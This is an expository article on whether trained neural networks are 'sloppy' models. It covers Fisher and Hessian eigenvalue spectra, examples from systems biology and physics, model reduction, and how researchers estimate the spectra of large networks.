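# Are neural networks sloppy models with few stiff, explainable directions?

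## What is a sloppy model?

A sloppy model is a mathematical model with many adjustable numbers, or parameters, whose behaviour depends strongly on a few combinations of them and ever more weakly on the rest. The name comes from work in the early 2000s on models of living cells. One of those models, of how growth factors set off signals inside a rat cell, has 48 unknown parameters, most of them reaction rates. After the model was fitted to 68 measurements, each parameter's plausible range still spanned more than a factor of 50. Yet Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues report in *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* that the fitted model gave usefully tight predictions of the cell's response to new interventions, and that experiments confirmed some of them. The data had fixed certain combinations of the parameters but not others, and the predictions depended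 only on the fixed ones.

A neural network also has many parameters, its weights, which training adjusts until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Large networks have billions of them. People have found short explanations for some of what trained networks do, but for other behaviors they have found nothing much shorter than the weights themselves. If networks are sloppy, the few combinations of weights that matter might explain this difference. Testing that requires an exact definition of "depends strongly".

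### Loss and divergence

Training lowers the loss, a number that measures how badly the network's predictions fit the examples. For a network that sorts inputs into classes, the prediction is a list of probabilities, one per class. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, which is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right class. An example adds 0 to the sum being averaged if that probability is 1, 0.69 if it is one half, and 4.6 if it is one in a hundred.

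The Kullback-Leibler divergence compares two lists of probabilities, p and q:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

The divergence is zero when the two lists agree, and it grows as it becomes easier to tell from data drawn from p that q is the wrong model. If p gives two classes 90% and 10%, and q gives them 80% and 20%, the divergence is about 0.037. If q gives them 50% each, it is 0.37. Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, shows that lowering the cross-entropy also lowers the divergence between the distribution of the data and the distribution that the network predicts. The divergence can also compare a network's predictions before and after a small change to its weights, and this comparison defines "depends strongly".

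If the parameters move by a small step d, the divergence between the old and new predictions is approximately ½ dᵀFd, where F is the Fisher information matrix. This matrix has one row and one column for each parameter. The entry for parameters i and j is the slope of a label's log-probability with respect to i times its slope with respect to j, averaged over the inputs and over labels drawn from the network's own predicted probabilities.

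A matrix of this kind has a set of mutually perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, each with a number called its eigenvalue. A direction here is a combination of parameters that change together in fixed proportions. A step of length s along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ changes the predictions by ½λs², and the effects of steps along different eigenvectors add up. The spectrum is the list of eigenvalues from largest to smallest. Directions with large eigenvalues are stiff, and directions with small ones are sloppy. Sensitivity is proportional to the square root of the eigenvalue, so a millionfold spread in the eigenvalues means a thousandfold difference in sensitivity, as *Extracting falsifiable predictions from sloppy models* (Gutenkunst, Casey and colleagues, 2007) points out.

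### Hessian, Gauss-Newton and Fisher

Much of the literature on neural networks instead reports the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Unlike the Fisher matrix, which depends only on the model's predictions, the Hessian also depends on the correct answers. Whether the two matrices agree depends on a third matrix related to both.

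The loss is a function of the network's outputs, which are a function of the weights, so the Hessian of the loss has two terms, H = G + R. The first, G, is the Gauss-Newton matrix. It is the average over the examples of JᵀAJ, where J (the Jacobian) holds the slopes of the outputs with respect to the weights and A is the curvature of the loss as a function of the outputs. G is also the Hessian the loss would have if the network were replaced by its linear approximation around the current weights. The second term, R, comes from the curvature of the network itself. It sums the second derivatives of each output with respect to the weights, multiplied by the slope of the loss with respect to that output.

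G equals the Fisher matrix for the two most common losses, squared error and cross-entropy on softmax outputs (softmax turns a network's raw outputs into probabilities). The tutorial *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025) derives this from the fact that, for these losses, the curvature A does not depend on which label is correct, so averaging over real labels gives the same result as averaging over labels drawn from the network. H equals G when R is zero, which happens if the network fits every example perfectly or if its outputs are linear in the weights. With either loss and a perfect fit, all three matrices are equal.

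Away from a perfect fit, the Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix can disagree even about the sign of the curvature. The tutorial shows this with a standard test function for optimisation methods, f = (1 − x₁)² + α(x₂ − x₁²)². With α = 10, at the point x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1, the curvature along x₁ is −38 according to the Hessian and +2 according to the Gauss-Newton matrix. The two values are equal wherever x₂ = x₁², because the second error term is zero there. So a Hessian spectrum can contain negative eigenvalues, which the Gauss-Newton and Fisher matrices never have, and a Hessian spectrum measured early in training need not resemble the Fisher spectrum. Martens also warns that many authors compute the "empirical Fisher", which uses the real labels in place of sampled ones, and call it the Fisher matrix, though in general it equals neither the Fisher nor the Gauss-Newton matrix.

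### Two decaying exponentials

The standard toy example, which Transtrum, Machta and colleagues (2015), in *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond*, use as their prototype, is a sum of exponential decays. Think of a sample that contains two radioactive substances, and of a counter that registers only their total:

y(t) = exp(−θ₁t) + exp(−θ₂t)

Suppose the true rates are θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 1.2, and we measure the total at times 0.5, 1 and 2. The derivative of the prediction with respect to each rate θᵢ is −t exp(−θᵢt). These derivatives form the Jacobian, which has a row for each time and a column for each rate.

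| Time | Slope in θ₁ | Slope in θ₂ | Total at rates 1 and 1.2 | Total at rates 1.095 and 1.095 | Total at rates 1.110 and 1.289 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.303 | −0.274 | 1.155 | 1.157 | 1.099 |
| 1 | −0.368 | −0.301 | 0.669 | 0.669 | 0.605 |
| 2 | −0.271 | −0.181 | 0.226 | 0.224 | 0.185 |

The two columns of slopes have nearly the same shape, so speeding up the first decay changes the counter's readings in almost the same way as speeding up the second. Multiplying the Jacobian's transpose by the Jacobian gives JᵀJ, which has 0.301 and 0.199 on the diagonal and 0.243 off it. For squared error and measurement noise of unit size, this matrix is both the Fisher matrix and the Gauss-Newton matrix. At a perfect fit, it is also the Hessian of half the squared error.

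Its eigenvalues are about 0.498 and 0.0014, a ratio of about 360. Along the stiff eigenvector, (0.78, 0.63), both rates rise together, while along the sloppy one, (0.63, −0.78), one rises as the other falls. If each measurement has an error of 0.01, the data determine the weighted sum 0.78θ₁ + 0.63θ₂ to within about 0.014, but leave the weighted difference 0.63θ₁ − 0.78θ₂ uncertain by about 0.27, which is more than the gap between the two true rates. The last columns of the table show the effect on the predictions. Setting both rates to 1.095, a move almost along the sloppy direction, changes the predictions by about 0.002 at most. A move of the same length along the stiff direction changes them by 0.04 to 0.06.

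Eigenvalues depend on the units of the parameters. Measuring the weighted difference in units nineteen times as large makes the two eigenvalues nearly equal without changing any prediction. Transtrum and colleagues note that a linear change of parameters can turn the Fisher matrix into any positive definite matrix. Physicists and biologists reduce the problem by taking logarithms of the parameters, so that only relative changes count, or by measuring how far the predictions themselves can range, which leads to the picture of a "hyper-ribbon". The choice of coordinates remains a concern for neural networks.

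### Sloppy spectra and their lookalikes

*Information geometry of multiparameter models* (Quinn, Abbott and colleagues, 2021) calls a model sloppy when its eigenvalues, and the widths of its set of possible predictions, are roughly evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale and span several decades (factors of ten). In the ideal case, each eigenvalue is smaller than the one before by a constant factor. The required spread is a matter of convention. *Cause and Cure of Sloppiness in Ordinary Differential Equation Models* (2014) cites a standard of six decades, while *Sloppy models can be identifiable* (2014) uses about three between the largest eigenvalue and the smallest. One large eigenvalue and one small one are not enough to make a model sloppy. The sum of two exponentials falls short of both standards, and two eigenvalues are too few to show whether the spacing is even. A sum of 48 exponentials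 is sloppy, but a plane fitted to data is not, because all its eigenvalues are roughly the same size.

The growth-factor model was typical of its field. Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues computed spectra for 17 published models of cell cycles, daily rhythms, metabolism and signalling, each with about ten to more than two hundred parameters. All 17 models were sloppy, and all but one had a spectrum spanning more than six decades. Because the spacing was even, no spectrum had a natural cutoff between parameter combinations that matter and those that do not.

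Two other patterns also produce very small eigenvalues and are easy to mistake for sloppiness. The first is exact redundancy. In a network of two linear layers, doubling the first layer's weights and halving the second's leaves every output unchanged, so the matrix has an eigenvalue of exactly zero. Redundancy can also come from a shortage of data. If a network has more weights than the number of training examples times the number of outputs, its Fisher matrix must have zero eigenvalues. These zeros mean that the model has spare parameters, but they don't determine how the remaining eigenvalues are spread.

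A single model can have both exactly redundant parameters and a sloppy spectrum. In *Optimization principles, revisited*, Bialek (2026) describes a simulated linear network of 100 neurons with 10,000 connections among them. Of these 10,000 parameters, 9,900 are redundant, because the weights that read out the network's activity can compensate for any change in them. The 100 nonzero eigenvalues span about five decades, nearly evenly on a logarithmic scale. A symmetry that holds only approximately can also produce many eigenvalues that are tiny but not zero. *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks* (2026) starts from a purely linear network, whose spectrum has a large block of exact zeros, and adds a weak nonlinearity of strength ε. The zeros become eigenvalues of order ε².

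A spectrum with a clean gap can also be mistaken for a sloppy one. It has a few large eigenvalues, then a wide empty range, then the rest. White, Tolman and colleagues (2016), in *The limitations of model-based experimental design and parameter estimation in sloppy systems*, trace this pattern to a "small parameter", such as the ratio between the timescales of a fast reaction and a slow one. When the fast reaction settles almost at once, its details hardly matter, and one can count the directions that do. A model can be sloppy without any such separation. Quinn and colleagues report that when every rate constant in a sloppy model of a cell's reaction network is set to one, the eigenvalues still spread roughly evenly over many decades. In a sloppy model, the number of important directions therefore depends on how much precision one asks for, whereas a gap makes that number a property of the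 model.

### Compact descriptions and the four claims

A compact description of a behaviour is much shorter than the list of weights but still predicts the behaviour, including under intervention, when someone changes the inputs or alters part of the model. This last condition is demanding because a description can match the total and still be wrong about the parts. For example, "twice a single decay at rate 1.095" is a shorter account of the two exponentials, and at time 1 it gives the right total to four decimal places. But if the second substance is removed from the sample, this account predicts that half the signal, 0.335, remains, while the true figure is 0.368.

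The idea that neural networks are sloppy models with few stiff, explainable directions, and that this is why some of their behaviours have compact descriptions, contains four separate claims:

- the spectrum is sloppy;
- the stiff directions are few;
- people can explain the stiff directions;
- the stiff directions are the reason why compact descriptions exist.

Each can be true while the next is false.

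A sloppy spectrum can have more than a few stiff directions. Cosmologists fit a standard model of the universe to the faint microwave radiation left over from its early history. Quinn and colleagues class that model as sloppy, yet the measurements are precise enough to determine all its parameters. White and colleagues discuss a similar case for the growth-factor model, in which five experiments, picked from more than 160,000 candidates, would in simulation determine all 48 parameters to within 10% while the spectrum stays sloppy. This matters more for neural networks because they are so large. If a network had a million weights and its eigenvalues were spread evenly over six orders of magnitude, its spectrum would be sloppy, but about 167,000 directions would lie within a factor of ten of the stiffest.

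Even when a model has few stiff directions, they can be hard to explain. Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues found that the stiffest eigenvectors of their 17 models tended to mix many parameters. They explain that a stiff eigenvector can include arbitrary amounts of unimportant directions alongside the combination that matters. A direction that mixes parameters can still have a plain meaning. For example, the stiff direction of the two exponentials mixes both rates and represents the overall speed of decay. But we know this from the formula, and could not have learned it from the eigenvalues alone.

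Explaining a stiff direction does not show that the direction makes any behaviour compact. *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues* derives a stiff direction for two-layer networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive signals on and replace negative ones with zero. Because the units' output is never negative, the slopes for different examples share a common average, and in wide networks one dominant eigenvector lines up with it. This fully explains a very stiff direction, but it would tell an investigator little about what the network had learned to do.

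Bialek also argues that sloppy directions in a genetic network do not imply that an equivalent network with fewer genes exists. The directions are combinations of parameters, and one cannot remove a combination the way one removes a gene. A shorter formula for the output may still exist, as it did for the two decays, but it need not correspond to a smaller network.

Compactness can have other sources. A model whose output depends only on the sum of a thousand parameters has a very short description because its parameters are exactly redundant. Its spectrum has one nonzero eigenvalue and 999 zeros, with no sloppy spread. The claim that stiffness explains compactness therefore needs separate evidence, from comparing behaviours that have short descriptions with behaviours that do not. The existing evidence is mixed. *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026)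 links the top of the spectrum to structure that many examples share and the bottom to memorised oddities, but in its experiment with partly corrupted labels, corrupted and clean examples contributed in a constant ratio across the spectrum.

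## Why can a sloppy model be replaced by a simpler one?

Physicists and biologists often replace a detailed model with a much simpler one and lose little accuracy. A drop of ink in still water contains many molecules, yet one number, the diffusion constant, is enough to predict how fast the ink spreads. In a few such cases, researchers have worked out how the simple model follows from the stiff directions of the detailed one, so we can judge neural networks against these cases.

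### Loose parameters and tight predictions

Brown and colleagues built the growth-factor model and fitted its parameters jointly to 14 experiments, most of which measured protein levels in cells. They noticed that the eigenvalues were evenly spaced, and the same pattern then appeared in models of the forces between atoms and in sums of exponentials. This prompted Gutenkunst and colleagues' survey of 17 models.

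For each model, they took the published parameter values, simulated the concentration of every molecular species over time, and calculated how much these curves would move if each parameter changed by a given percentage. Using simulated rather than laboratory data made this a best case, because the data were complete and the model was exactly right. Even so, with 100 data points per parameter, each with a 10% error, most of the models had many parameters that were uncertain by more than 100%.

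The growth-factor model shows why the predictions were more precise than the parameters. The joint fit tightly predicted the activity of a signalling protein called ERK after a dose of growth factor, with one branch of the pathway blocked. To match that by measuring parameters one at a time, biologists would need 25% precision on all 24 parameters that affect the prediction. If they measured 23 of them that well and knew the last only to within a factor of 1,000, the prediction would probably be useless, even though they would know every parameter more precisely than the joint fit determined it.

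When rates are fitted jointly, errors in some compensate for errors in others, because any combination of values that changed the measured behaviour would have fitted badly. The remaining errors therefore lie along sloppy directions. Errors in separately measured rates are independent, so some of the error lies along stiff directions and changes the predictions.

### Smooth curves and thin manifolds

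Sloppiness is common because most models respond smoothly when an experimenter varies a control such as time or dose. Over a limited range, a smooth curve is nearly a polynomial of low degree. Quinn and colleagues review a proof that this limits what a model can predict, whatever its parameters. Its simplest version starts by writing the model's output as a power series in time:

y(t) = a₀ + a₁t + a₂t² + a₃t³ + …

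The parameters affect the output only through the coefficients aₖ. Suppose every coefficient lies between −1 and 1, and all measurements are taken between times −1/R and 1/R, with R greater than 1. The term of degree k then contributes at most R⁻ᵏ. If R is 2, the term of degree ten contributes at most 0.001, and all terms from degree ten up contribute at most 0.002 in total. A smoother model has a larger R, so its higher terms matter even less.

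Prediction space has one axis for each measurement, so each point in it is a complete set of predictions. The points that the model can reach by changing its parameters form the model manifold. The first k terms of the series, from degree 0 to degree k − 1, span a flat k-dimensional slice of prediction space, and every point of the manifold lies within a distance proportional to R⁻ᵏ of that slice. The successive widths of the manifold therefore shrink at least as fast as a constant times R⁻ᵏ. A ribbon's length is many times its width, and its width is many times its thickness. A manifold that continues this pattern through many dimensions is called a hyper-ribbon.

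The actual widths can shrink faster than this, because different powers of t have similar shapes. The predictions are the coefficients multiplied by a Vandermonde matrix V, whose entry for time tⱼ and power k is tⱼᵏ. For the five times −0.5, −0.25, 0, 0.25 and 0.5, and the powers from 0 to 4, the singular values of V are 2.25, 0.81, 0.24, 0.058 and 0.011. These are the factors by which V stretches or shrinks a set of perpendicular directions, and each is about three to five times smaller than the one before. The eigenvalues of VᵀV are the squares of these numbers, and they span more than four orders of magnitude, even though every coefficient has the same limits.

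Each column of the Jacobian shows how the predicted curve changes with one parameter, and this change is usually a smooth function of time too. The Jacobian is then approximately V multiplied by a second matrix, which contains the derivatives of the coefficients with respect to the parameters. Unless this second matrix amplifies what V shrinks, the Jacobian's singular values also fall rapidly, so the Fisher matrix JᵀJ has a sloppy spectrum.

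Smoothness also explains why sloppy models can predict well. Once the data fix a smooth curve at several times, it can vary only a little between them. Transtrum and colleagues therefore describe a sloppy model as a way of interpolating between observations. Such a model can predict well under conditions between the measured ones even when its parameters are almost unknown, but this argument doesn't extend to conditions far outside them.

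Quinn and colleagues show that one bound of this kind covers three unrelated models: a sum of exponentials, the speed of an enzyme reaction, and the number of people infected in an epidemic. The proof applies to models fit by least squares. Models that predict probabilities often have hyper-ribbons too, but the evidence for those comes from measuring their widths. The number of controls also matters. With one control there is one term of each degree, but with ten there are ten terms of degree one and 55 of degree two, so the widths shrink in groups that grow with the degree. An image classifier has thousands of input values, so smoothness alone does not guarantee that it has few stiff directions.

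### Coarse-graining

Physicists derived simple theories from complicated ones by coarse-graining long before anyone spoke of sloppiness. Coarse-graining replaces a detailed description with one that keeps only what matters at a larger scale. *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* (Machta, Chachra and colleagues, 2013) calculates what coarse-graining does to the Fisher matrix in two models whose simple theory was already known.

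The first is a model of diffusion. Particles start at one site on a line and at each time step either stay put or hop up to three sites to the left or right. The model has seven parameters, one for each possible move, and the observer sees only how many particles are at each site. After one step, the density at each site directly gives one parameter. The Fisher matrix is the identity, so all seven directions are equally stiff.

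After several steps, the parameters become hard to tell apart. The derivative of the density after t steps with respect to the chance of a given hop is t times the density after t − 1 steps, shifted by the length of that hop. When t is 1, the shifted densities are single spikes at different sites, so they do not overlap. When t is 2 and all seven chances are equal, the shifted densities for neighbouring hop lengths overlap by 0.86, on a scale where identical shapes score 1. By the seventh step, the overlap is 0.99. The columns of the Jacobian are then nearly parallel, as they were for the two decaying exponentials, and the eigenvalues spread over many orders of magnitude.

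The directions that remain stiff correspond to the three coefficients of the diffusion equation. The stiffest changes the total number of particles, the next their average drift, and the third the diffusion constant. The other four directions change finer features of the density's shape, such as its skew, which become steadily harder to detect as time passes. The diffusion constant also becomes harder to measure, but more slowly. If the particles neither drift nor change in number, the diffusion constant is the stiffest direction left.

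The second is the Ising model of a magnet, a square grid of "spins" that each point up or down. Machta and colleagues gave it 13 parameters: an external magnetic field and 12 strengths of interaction between nearby spins. They simulated a 64 by 64 grid at the critical point, the temperature below which the material becomes magnetic. They then coarse-grained it by hiding every second spin in a checkerboard pattern, then half of the remaining spins, and so on.

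Before any coarse-graining, the Ising model had two large eigenvalues, which correspond to the temperature and the magnetic field. The other 11 were similar in size to one another, so the spectrum was not yet sloppy. As coarse-graining hid more of the spins, the two large eigenvalues hardly changed, because temperature and field affect the overall magnetisation and the size of the magnetic patches, which an observer can judge from a fraction of the spins. The other eigenvalues fell. According to the theory that Quinn and colleagues set out, each eigenvalue in one group halves at each step, in line with the number of visible spins, while in other groups it drops to a quarter or an eighth of its previous size. After five steps, an eigenvalue in the fastest-falling group is about 33,000 times smaller than at the start.

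This matches a distinction from the renormalisation group, a method physicists use to track how a system's parameters change as they describe it at larger scales. Near a critical point, small changes in most combinations of parameters, called irrelevant, fade as the scale grows, while changes in the relevant combinations grow. Machta and colleagues kept the original parameters and coarsened only the observations, but they found the same division. Fisher eigenvalues shrink under coarse-graining except in the relevant directions. In these models, stiff directions thus correspond to relevant ones and sloppy directions to irrelevant ones, and the renormalisation group explains why.

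For a model of a cell, the correspondence is only an analogy. The diffusion and Ising models have clear small and large scales, and the ratio between them accounts for the models' sloppiness. The growth-factor model has no such pair of scales, and nobody knows how to coarsen it step by step as one can the other two. *Invariance before structure* (2026) makes a related distinction that matters for neural networks, between compressing a system's parameters, which is the subject here, and compressing its states, where a coarse description of what the system is doing predicts its future better than the full description does.

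### Finding a simpler model at the edge

The manifold boundary approximation method simplifies a model without needing two scales. It relies on the fact that many parameters can go to zero or infinity while the predictions stay finite, which gives the model manifold edges. On each edge the model has one parameter fewer. The manifold of the two decaying exponentials, for instance, has an edge where the two rates are equal, and the description "twice a single decay" lies on it. Because a hyper-ribbon is so thin in its sloppy directions, some edge is usually close to the best fit. As Quinn and colleagues describe it, the method works roughly as follows:

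1. Fit the full model, compute the Fisher matrix at the best fit, and pick the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue.
2. Follow a geodesic, the equivalent of a straight line on a curved surface, in that direction and in the opposite one until it reaches an edge.
3. See which parameters run to zero or infinity along the way, and in what proportion.
4. Rewrite the model so that a single combination of parameters goes to zero at the edge, and set that combination to zero.
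5. Refit the remaining parameters, and start again unless the model is already simple enough.

One example is a standard rate law for enzymes, which gives the speed of a reaction as Vs/(K + s). Here s is the concentration of the substance the enzyme acts on, V is the maximum speed, and K is the concentration at which the reaction runs at half that speed. Suppose V and K are both 10, and we measure the speed at concentrations of 0.5, 1 and 1.5.

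With V and K on logarithmic scales, the Fisher matrix has eigenvalues of about 4.9 and 0.001. The sloppy eigenvector is (0.66, 0.75), so moving along it raises V and K by nearly the same factor. If we follow the geodesic in this direction, both go to infinity while their ratio approaches a fixed value. The rate law can be written as (V/K)s/(1 + s/K). At the edge, 1/K is zero, so the rate law becomes (V/K)s, a straight line with one parameter. In the opposite direction, K goes to zero and the speed becomes V at every concentration. That edge is about twelve times as far from the data as the first, so it gives a much worse approximation.

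| Concentration | Full rate law | Straight line, V/K = 1 | Straight line after refitting, V/K = 0.887 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.476 | 0.500 | 0.443 |
| 1 | 0.909 | 1.000 | 0.887 |
| 1.5 | 1.304 | 1.500 | 1.330 |
| 100 | 9.09 | 100 | 88.7 |

Refitting reduces the largest error at the three measured concentrations from 0.196 to 0.033. If the measurements have errors of 0.1, they cannot distinguish the straight line from the full law. But at a concentration of 100, the straight line is wrong by a factor of almost ten. The line fits the measurements because they did not reach concentrations where the value of K matters, even though K is not infinite or especially large. The simpler model is valid only at concentrations where K's value still doesn't matter.

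The method also works on large models. White and colleagues report that it reduced the growth-factor model from 48 parameters to 18, and that the reduced model still explains the original observations. The eigenvalues of the full model span more than 16 decades, while those of the reduced model span fewer than four, and the data determine all 18 parameters. But the method can miss simplifications that do not lie on an edge. For example, in a magnet whose interactions can be positive or negative, setting some of them to zero is a natural simplification, but zero is in the middle of their range.

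### Can better experiments fix the sloppy parameters?

Gutenkunst and colleagues concluded that modellers should concentrate on predictions, because precise parameter values would be hard to get. Critics objected that the difficulty depends on which experiments are done. In *Sloppy Models, Parameter Uncertainty, and the Role of Experimental Design*, Apgar, Witmer and colleagues (2010) found the five experiments already mentioned, which in simulation determine every parameter of the growth-factor model. The candidate experiments combined different doses of two growth factors with hundredfold changes in the levels of up to three proteins. The best single experiment determined only 29 parameter directions to within 10%, so the team added others one at a time, choosing each to determine directions that the earlier ones had not. Twenty experiments picked at random were not enough to determine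 every parameter.

In the enzyme example, only the ratio V/K affects the speed at low concentrations, so repeating measurements there can't efficiently separate V from K. Apgar and colleagues found that many enzymes in the model normally operate in this range, and that some of the selected experiments raised the concentrations enough to determine V and K separately.

*Comment on “Sloppy models, parameter uncertainty, and the role of experimental design”* attributes some of the improvement to a much larger number of effective data points. White and colleagues put the five designed experiments at 7,000 data points, about a hundred times as many as Brown and colleagues had.

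A second objection is that "sloppy" does not mean "unidentifiable", although some modellers had taken it to. A parameter is identifiable if the data can determine its value. *On the relationship between sloppiness and identifiability* (Chis, Villaverde and colleagues, 2016) shows that sloppiness depends on the ratios between eigenvalues, whereas identifiability depends on their absolute size. If better data multiply every eigenvalue by 100, all uncertainties fall tenfold, but the model is as sloppy as before.

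Chis and colleagues simulated a chain of 14 chemical reactions with 16 parameters. After one ordinary experiment and two designed ones, the data determined every parameter to within about 10%, though the largest eigenvalue was still about 5,000 times the smallest. Reducing sloppiness was also a poor goal for designing experiments. When they added just one experiment, chosen to make the eigenvalues as even as possible, one parameter remained uncertain by 52%. With two standard designs that aim to maximise information, the largest uncertainties were 23% and 26%.

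The definition of sloppiness is not settled. Dufresne, Harrington and Raman define it by comparing two measures of distance between parameter values, one that comes from measurement noise and a reference that the modeller chooses. In *Sloppiness*, Jagadeesan, Raman and Tangirala (2023) use the word for large regions of parameter values that give nearly identical predictions. A matrix computed at a single point may not reveal these regions.

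White and colleagues accept that good experiments can determine the parameters of a sloppy model, but argue that the model may stop working under those experiments. Every model leaves something out, and experiments that make its sloppy directions matter can make the omitted details matter too. To test this, they built a more detailed version of the growth-factor model to stand in for a real cell. It replaced the rate law Vs/(K + s) with the two-step reaction that the law approximates, which raised the number of parameters from 48 to 70. They then ran the five designed experiments on the detailed model and fitted the original model to the results.

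The original model could not fit the data from the new experiments. Its total squared error, in units of the measurement noise, should have been about 7,000 but never fell below 96,000, even though each rate law on its own was accurate to within 10%. About 60 directions mattered in these experiments, but the model had only 48 parameters. Parameter uncertainty rose from 10% to as much as 40%, still far below the original factor of 50, but the model could no longer predict.

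That test was a simulation, but White and colleagues found the same problem in real data on how gut cells repair their DNA after radiation. A six-parameter model fitted the first 19 experiments reasonably well, with an estimated model error of 0.76 times the measurement noise. After they added experiments designed to determine the model's parameters, bringing the total to 35, the estimated model error rose to twice the noise.

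Sloppiness does not make parameters unknowable, as the critics point out, but the replies show why knowing them can be less useful than it sounds. A simple model works for the range of experiments in which the details it omits are sloppy. Outside that range, a different model may be needed, because better parameter values will not add a missing mechanism.

### When does a stiff direction explain something?

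A large eigenvalue shows that some combination of parameters affects a particular set of measurements. The combination counts as an explanation only if it corresponds to a quantity that people can define without the eigenvector. The diffusion constant, which sets how fast a cloud of particles spreads, is such a quantity, and so is V/K, the slope of reaction speed against concentration when concentration is low. In both cases, someone derived the link from the equations. Such a derivation is rarely available for a large biological model, whose stiff eigenvectors usually mix many parameters. An edge of the manifold is often a better guide there, because it gives a simpler formula that does not depend on the units of the parameters.

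The quantity must also account for what happens when the details change. Quinn and colleagues compare a particle that hops to sites within a square with one that hops to sites within a triangle. Neither drifts, and both have the same diffusion constant. Their distributions look different after one step but almost the same after several. The diffusion constant explains the spreading because changing the hops but not the constant soon makes almost no difference, while changing the constant alters the spread by a predictable amount. The enzyme behaves similarly at low concentrations, where doubling both V and K hardly changes the speed but doubling V alone doubles it.

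Finally, we need to know the range over which the simpler model is valid, and good predictions within that range do not prove that its parts are right. Gutenkunst and colleagues warn that a single pathway in a model, with suitably adjusted parameters, may stand in for two parallel pathways in the cell. Such a model could fit the data, have clear stiff directions and correctly predict further experiments that leave both pathways intact. The error would appear only when someone blocked one pathway and the cell kept responding through the other.

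## Do trained neural networks have a sloppy spectrum?

The eigenvalues of a trained network span many orders of magnitude, as those of a sloppy model do. But a sloppy model's eigenvalues are also spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, and detailed measurements of two networks gave different results on this. The spacing was nearly even in a small image classifier, while in a language model the eigenvalues clustered toward the small end. This difference affects how many directions count as stiff. Part of it may come from how researchers estimate the spectrum, since the matrix is too large for any computer to store.

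### Estimating the spectrum of a matrix too large to store

The growth-factor model has 48 parameters, so its Fisher matrix is 48 × 48 and a laptop can find the eigenvalues instantly. A language model with 168 million weights, which is small by current standards, has a Hessian with 2.8 × 10¹⁶ entries, which would fill more than 100 million gigabytes. Researchers therefore only multiply the Hessian by vectors, which they can do without computing its individual entries.

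The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes with respect to every weight, and training computes it at every step. The product of the Hessian H and a vector v is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move along v. One way to get it is to compute the gradient at two nearby points and compare:

Hv ≈ [∇L(θ + εv) − ∇L(θ − εv)] / 2ε

Here θ stands for the weights, ∇L for the gradient and ε for a small step. Automatic differentiation, the technique that computes gradients, can also compute the Hessian-vector product without a finite step. Either method takes about as much computation as a few gradients.

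Stochastic Lanczos quadrature turns these products into an estimate of the spectrum:

1. Choose a random vector of length one.
2. Multiply the latest vector by the Hessian, subtract whatever part of the result lies along the earlier vectors, and rescale the remainder to length one. Repeat until there are m vectors, all perpendicular to one another.
3. Work out how the Hessian acts within the space that these vectors span. This gives a small matrix with m rows, whose eigenvalues (the Ritz values) are easy to compute.
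4. Give each Ritz value a weight, which is the squared overlap between its eigenvector and the starting vector. The weights add up to one. A weight times the number of parameters estimates how many of the Hessian's eigenvalues that Ritz value stands for.

Suppose a matrix has 1,000 eigenvalues, one equal to 100 and the others evenly spaced between 0 and 1. If the starting vector overlaps equally with every eigenvector, two steps give Ritz values of about 99.2 and 0.50, which represent about 1 and 999 eigenvalues respectively. The method finds the outlier almost exactly but replaces all the others with a single typical value. Further steps split those 999 eigenvalues into smaller groups.

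The number of steps therefore limits how small an eigenvalue one can resolve. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule of thumb that m steps resolve eigenvalues down to about the largest one divided by m². Ten steps reach eigenvalues 100 times smaller than the largest, 90 steps about 8,000 times smaller, and 1,200 steps more than a million times smaller.

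Mathematical guarantees are much weaker than this rule. *Analysis of stochastic Lanczos quadrature for spectrum approximation* (2021) bounds the error only relative to the full range of the eigenvalues, so even a relatively small error can be larger than the eigenvalues in the tail. *Randomized algorithms in numerical linear algebra for scientific computing* (2026) shows that, for eigenvalues between −1 and 1, an average error of ε needs at most 38/ε steps. By that formula, 1,200 steps guarantee an average error of about 0.03, which is far too large for studying eigenvalues near one millionth. Describing the tail therefore requires error bars for the particular matrix. The number of random starting vectors matters less, since the 38/ε bound requires only one for a very large matrix.

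The Fisher matrix allows another shortcut, because it is an average over examples. For n images and C classes, researchers compute the slopes of each log-probability with respect to the weights, multiply them by the square root of the probability that the network gives to that class, and divide them by √n. Each resulting list of slopes is a column of a matrix A, which has one row per weight and nC columns. The estimated Fisher matrix is AAᵀ. The matrix AᵀA has the same nonzero eigenvalues but only nC rows, so a computer can find all of them directly. The estimate has at most nC nonzero eigenvalues, even if the true matrix has more. Researchers can check the estimate by adding images until the shape of the spectrum stops changing.

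Computing a spectrum for each layer separately also saves work and can be informative, but it doesn't give the spectrum of the whole network because it ignores how layers interact. In *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, Granziol and Juarev (2026) multiplied the Hessian of a language model with 600 million weights by a random vector, with and without the terms that link different layers. Leaving those terms out produced an average relative error of 94%.

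### Outliers and a crowd near zero

In *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, Sagun, Bottou and LeCun (2016) computed exact Hessians for very small networks. In networks that classified 1,000 images of handwritten digits, most eigenvalues were close to zero and a few were much larger. Enlarging the network added more eigenvalues near zero but changed the large ones little. On a simpler task, separating two clouds of points, networks with 18 to 434 weights all had two isolated eigenvalues. These grew when the clouds overlapped more, so they depended on the data.

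Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019), in *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, used 90 Lanczos steps to estimate the Hessian spectrum of networks with more than ten million weights. They first checked the method on a network with 15,910 weights, where their estimate closely matched the exact spectrum. In the large networks, more than 99.99% of the eigenvalues were close to zero.

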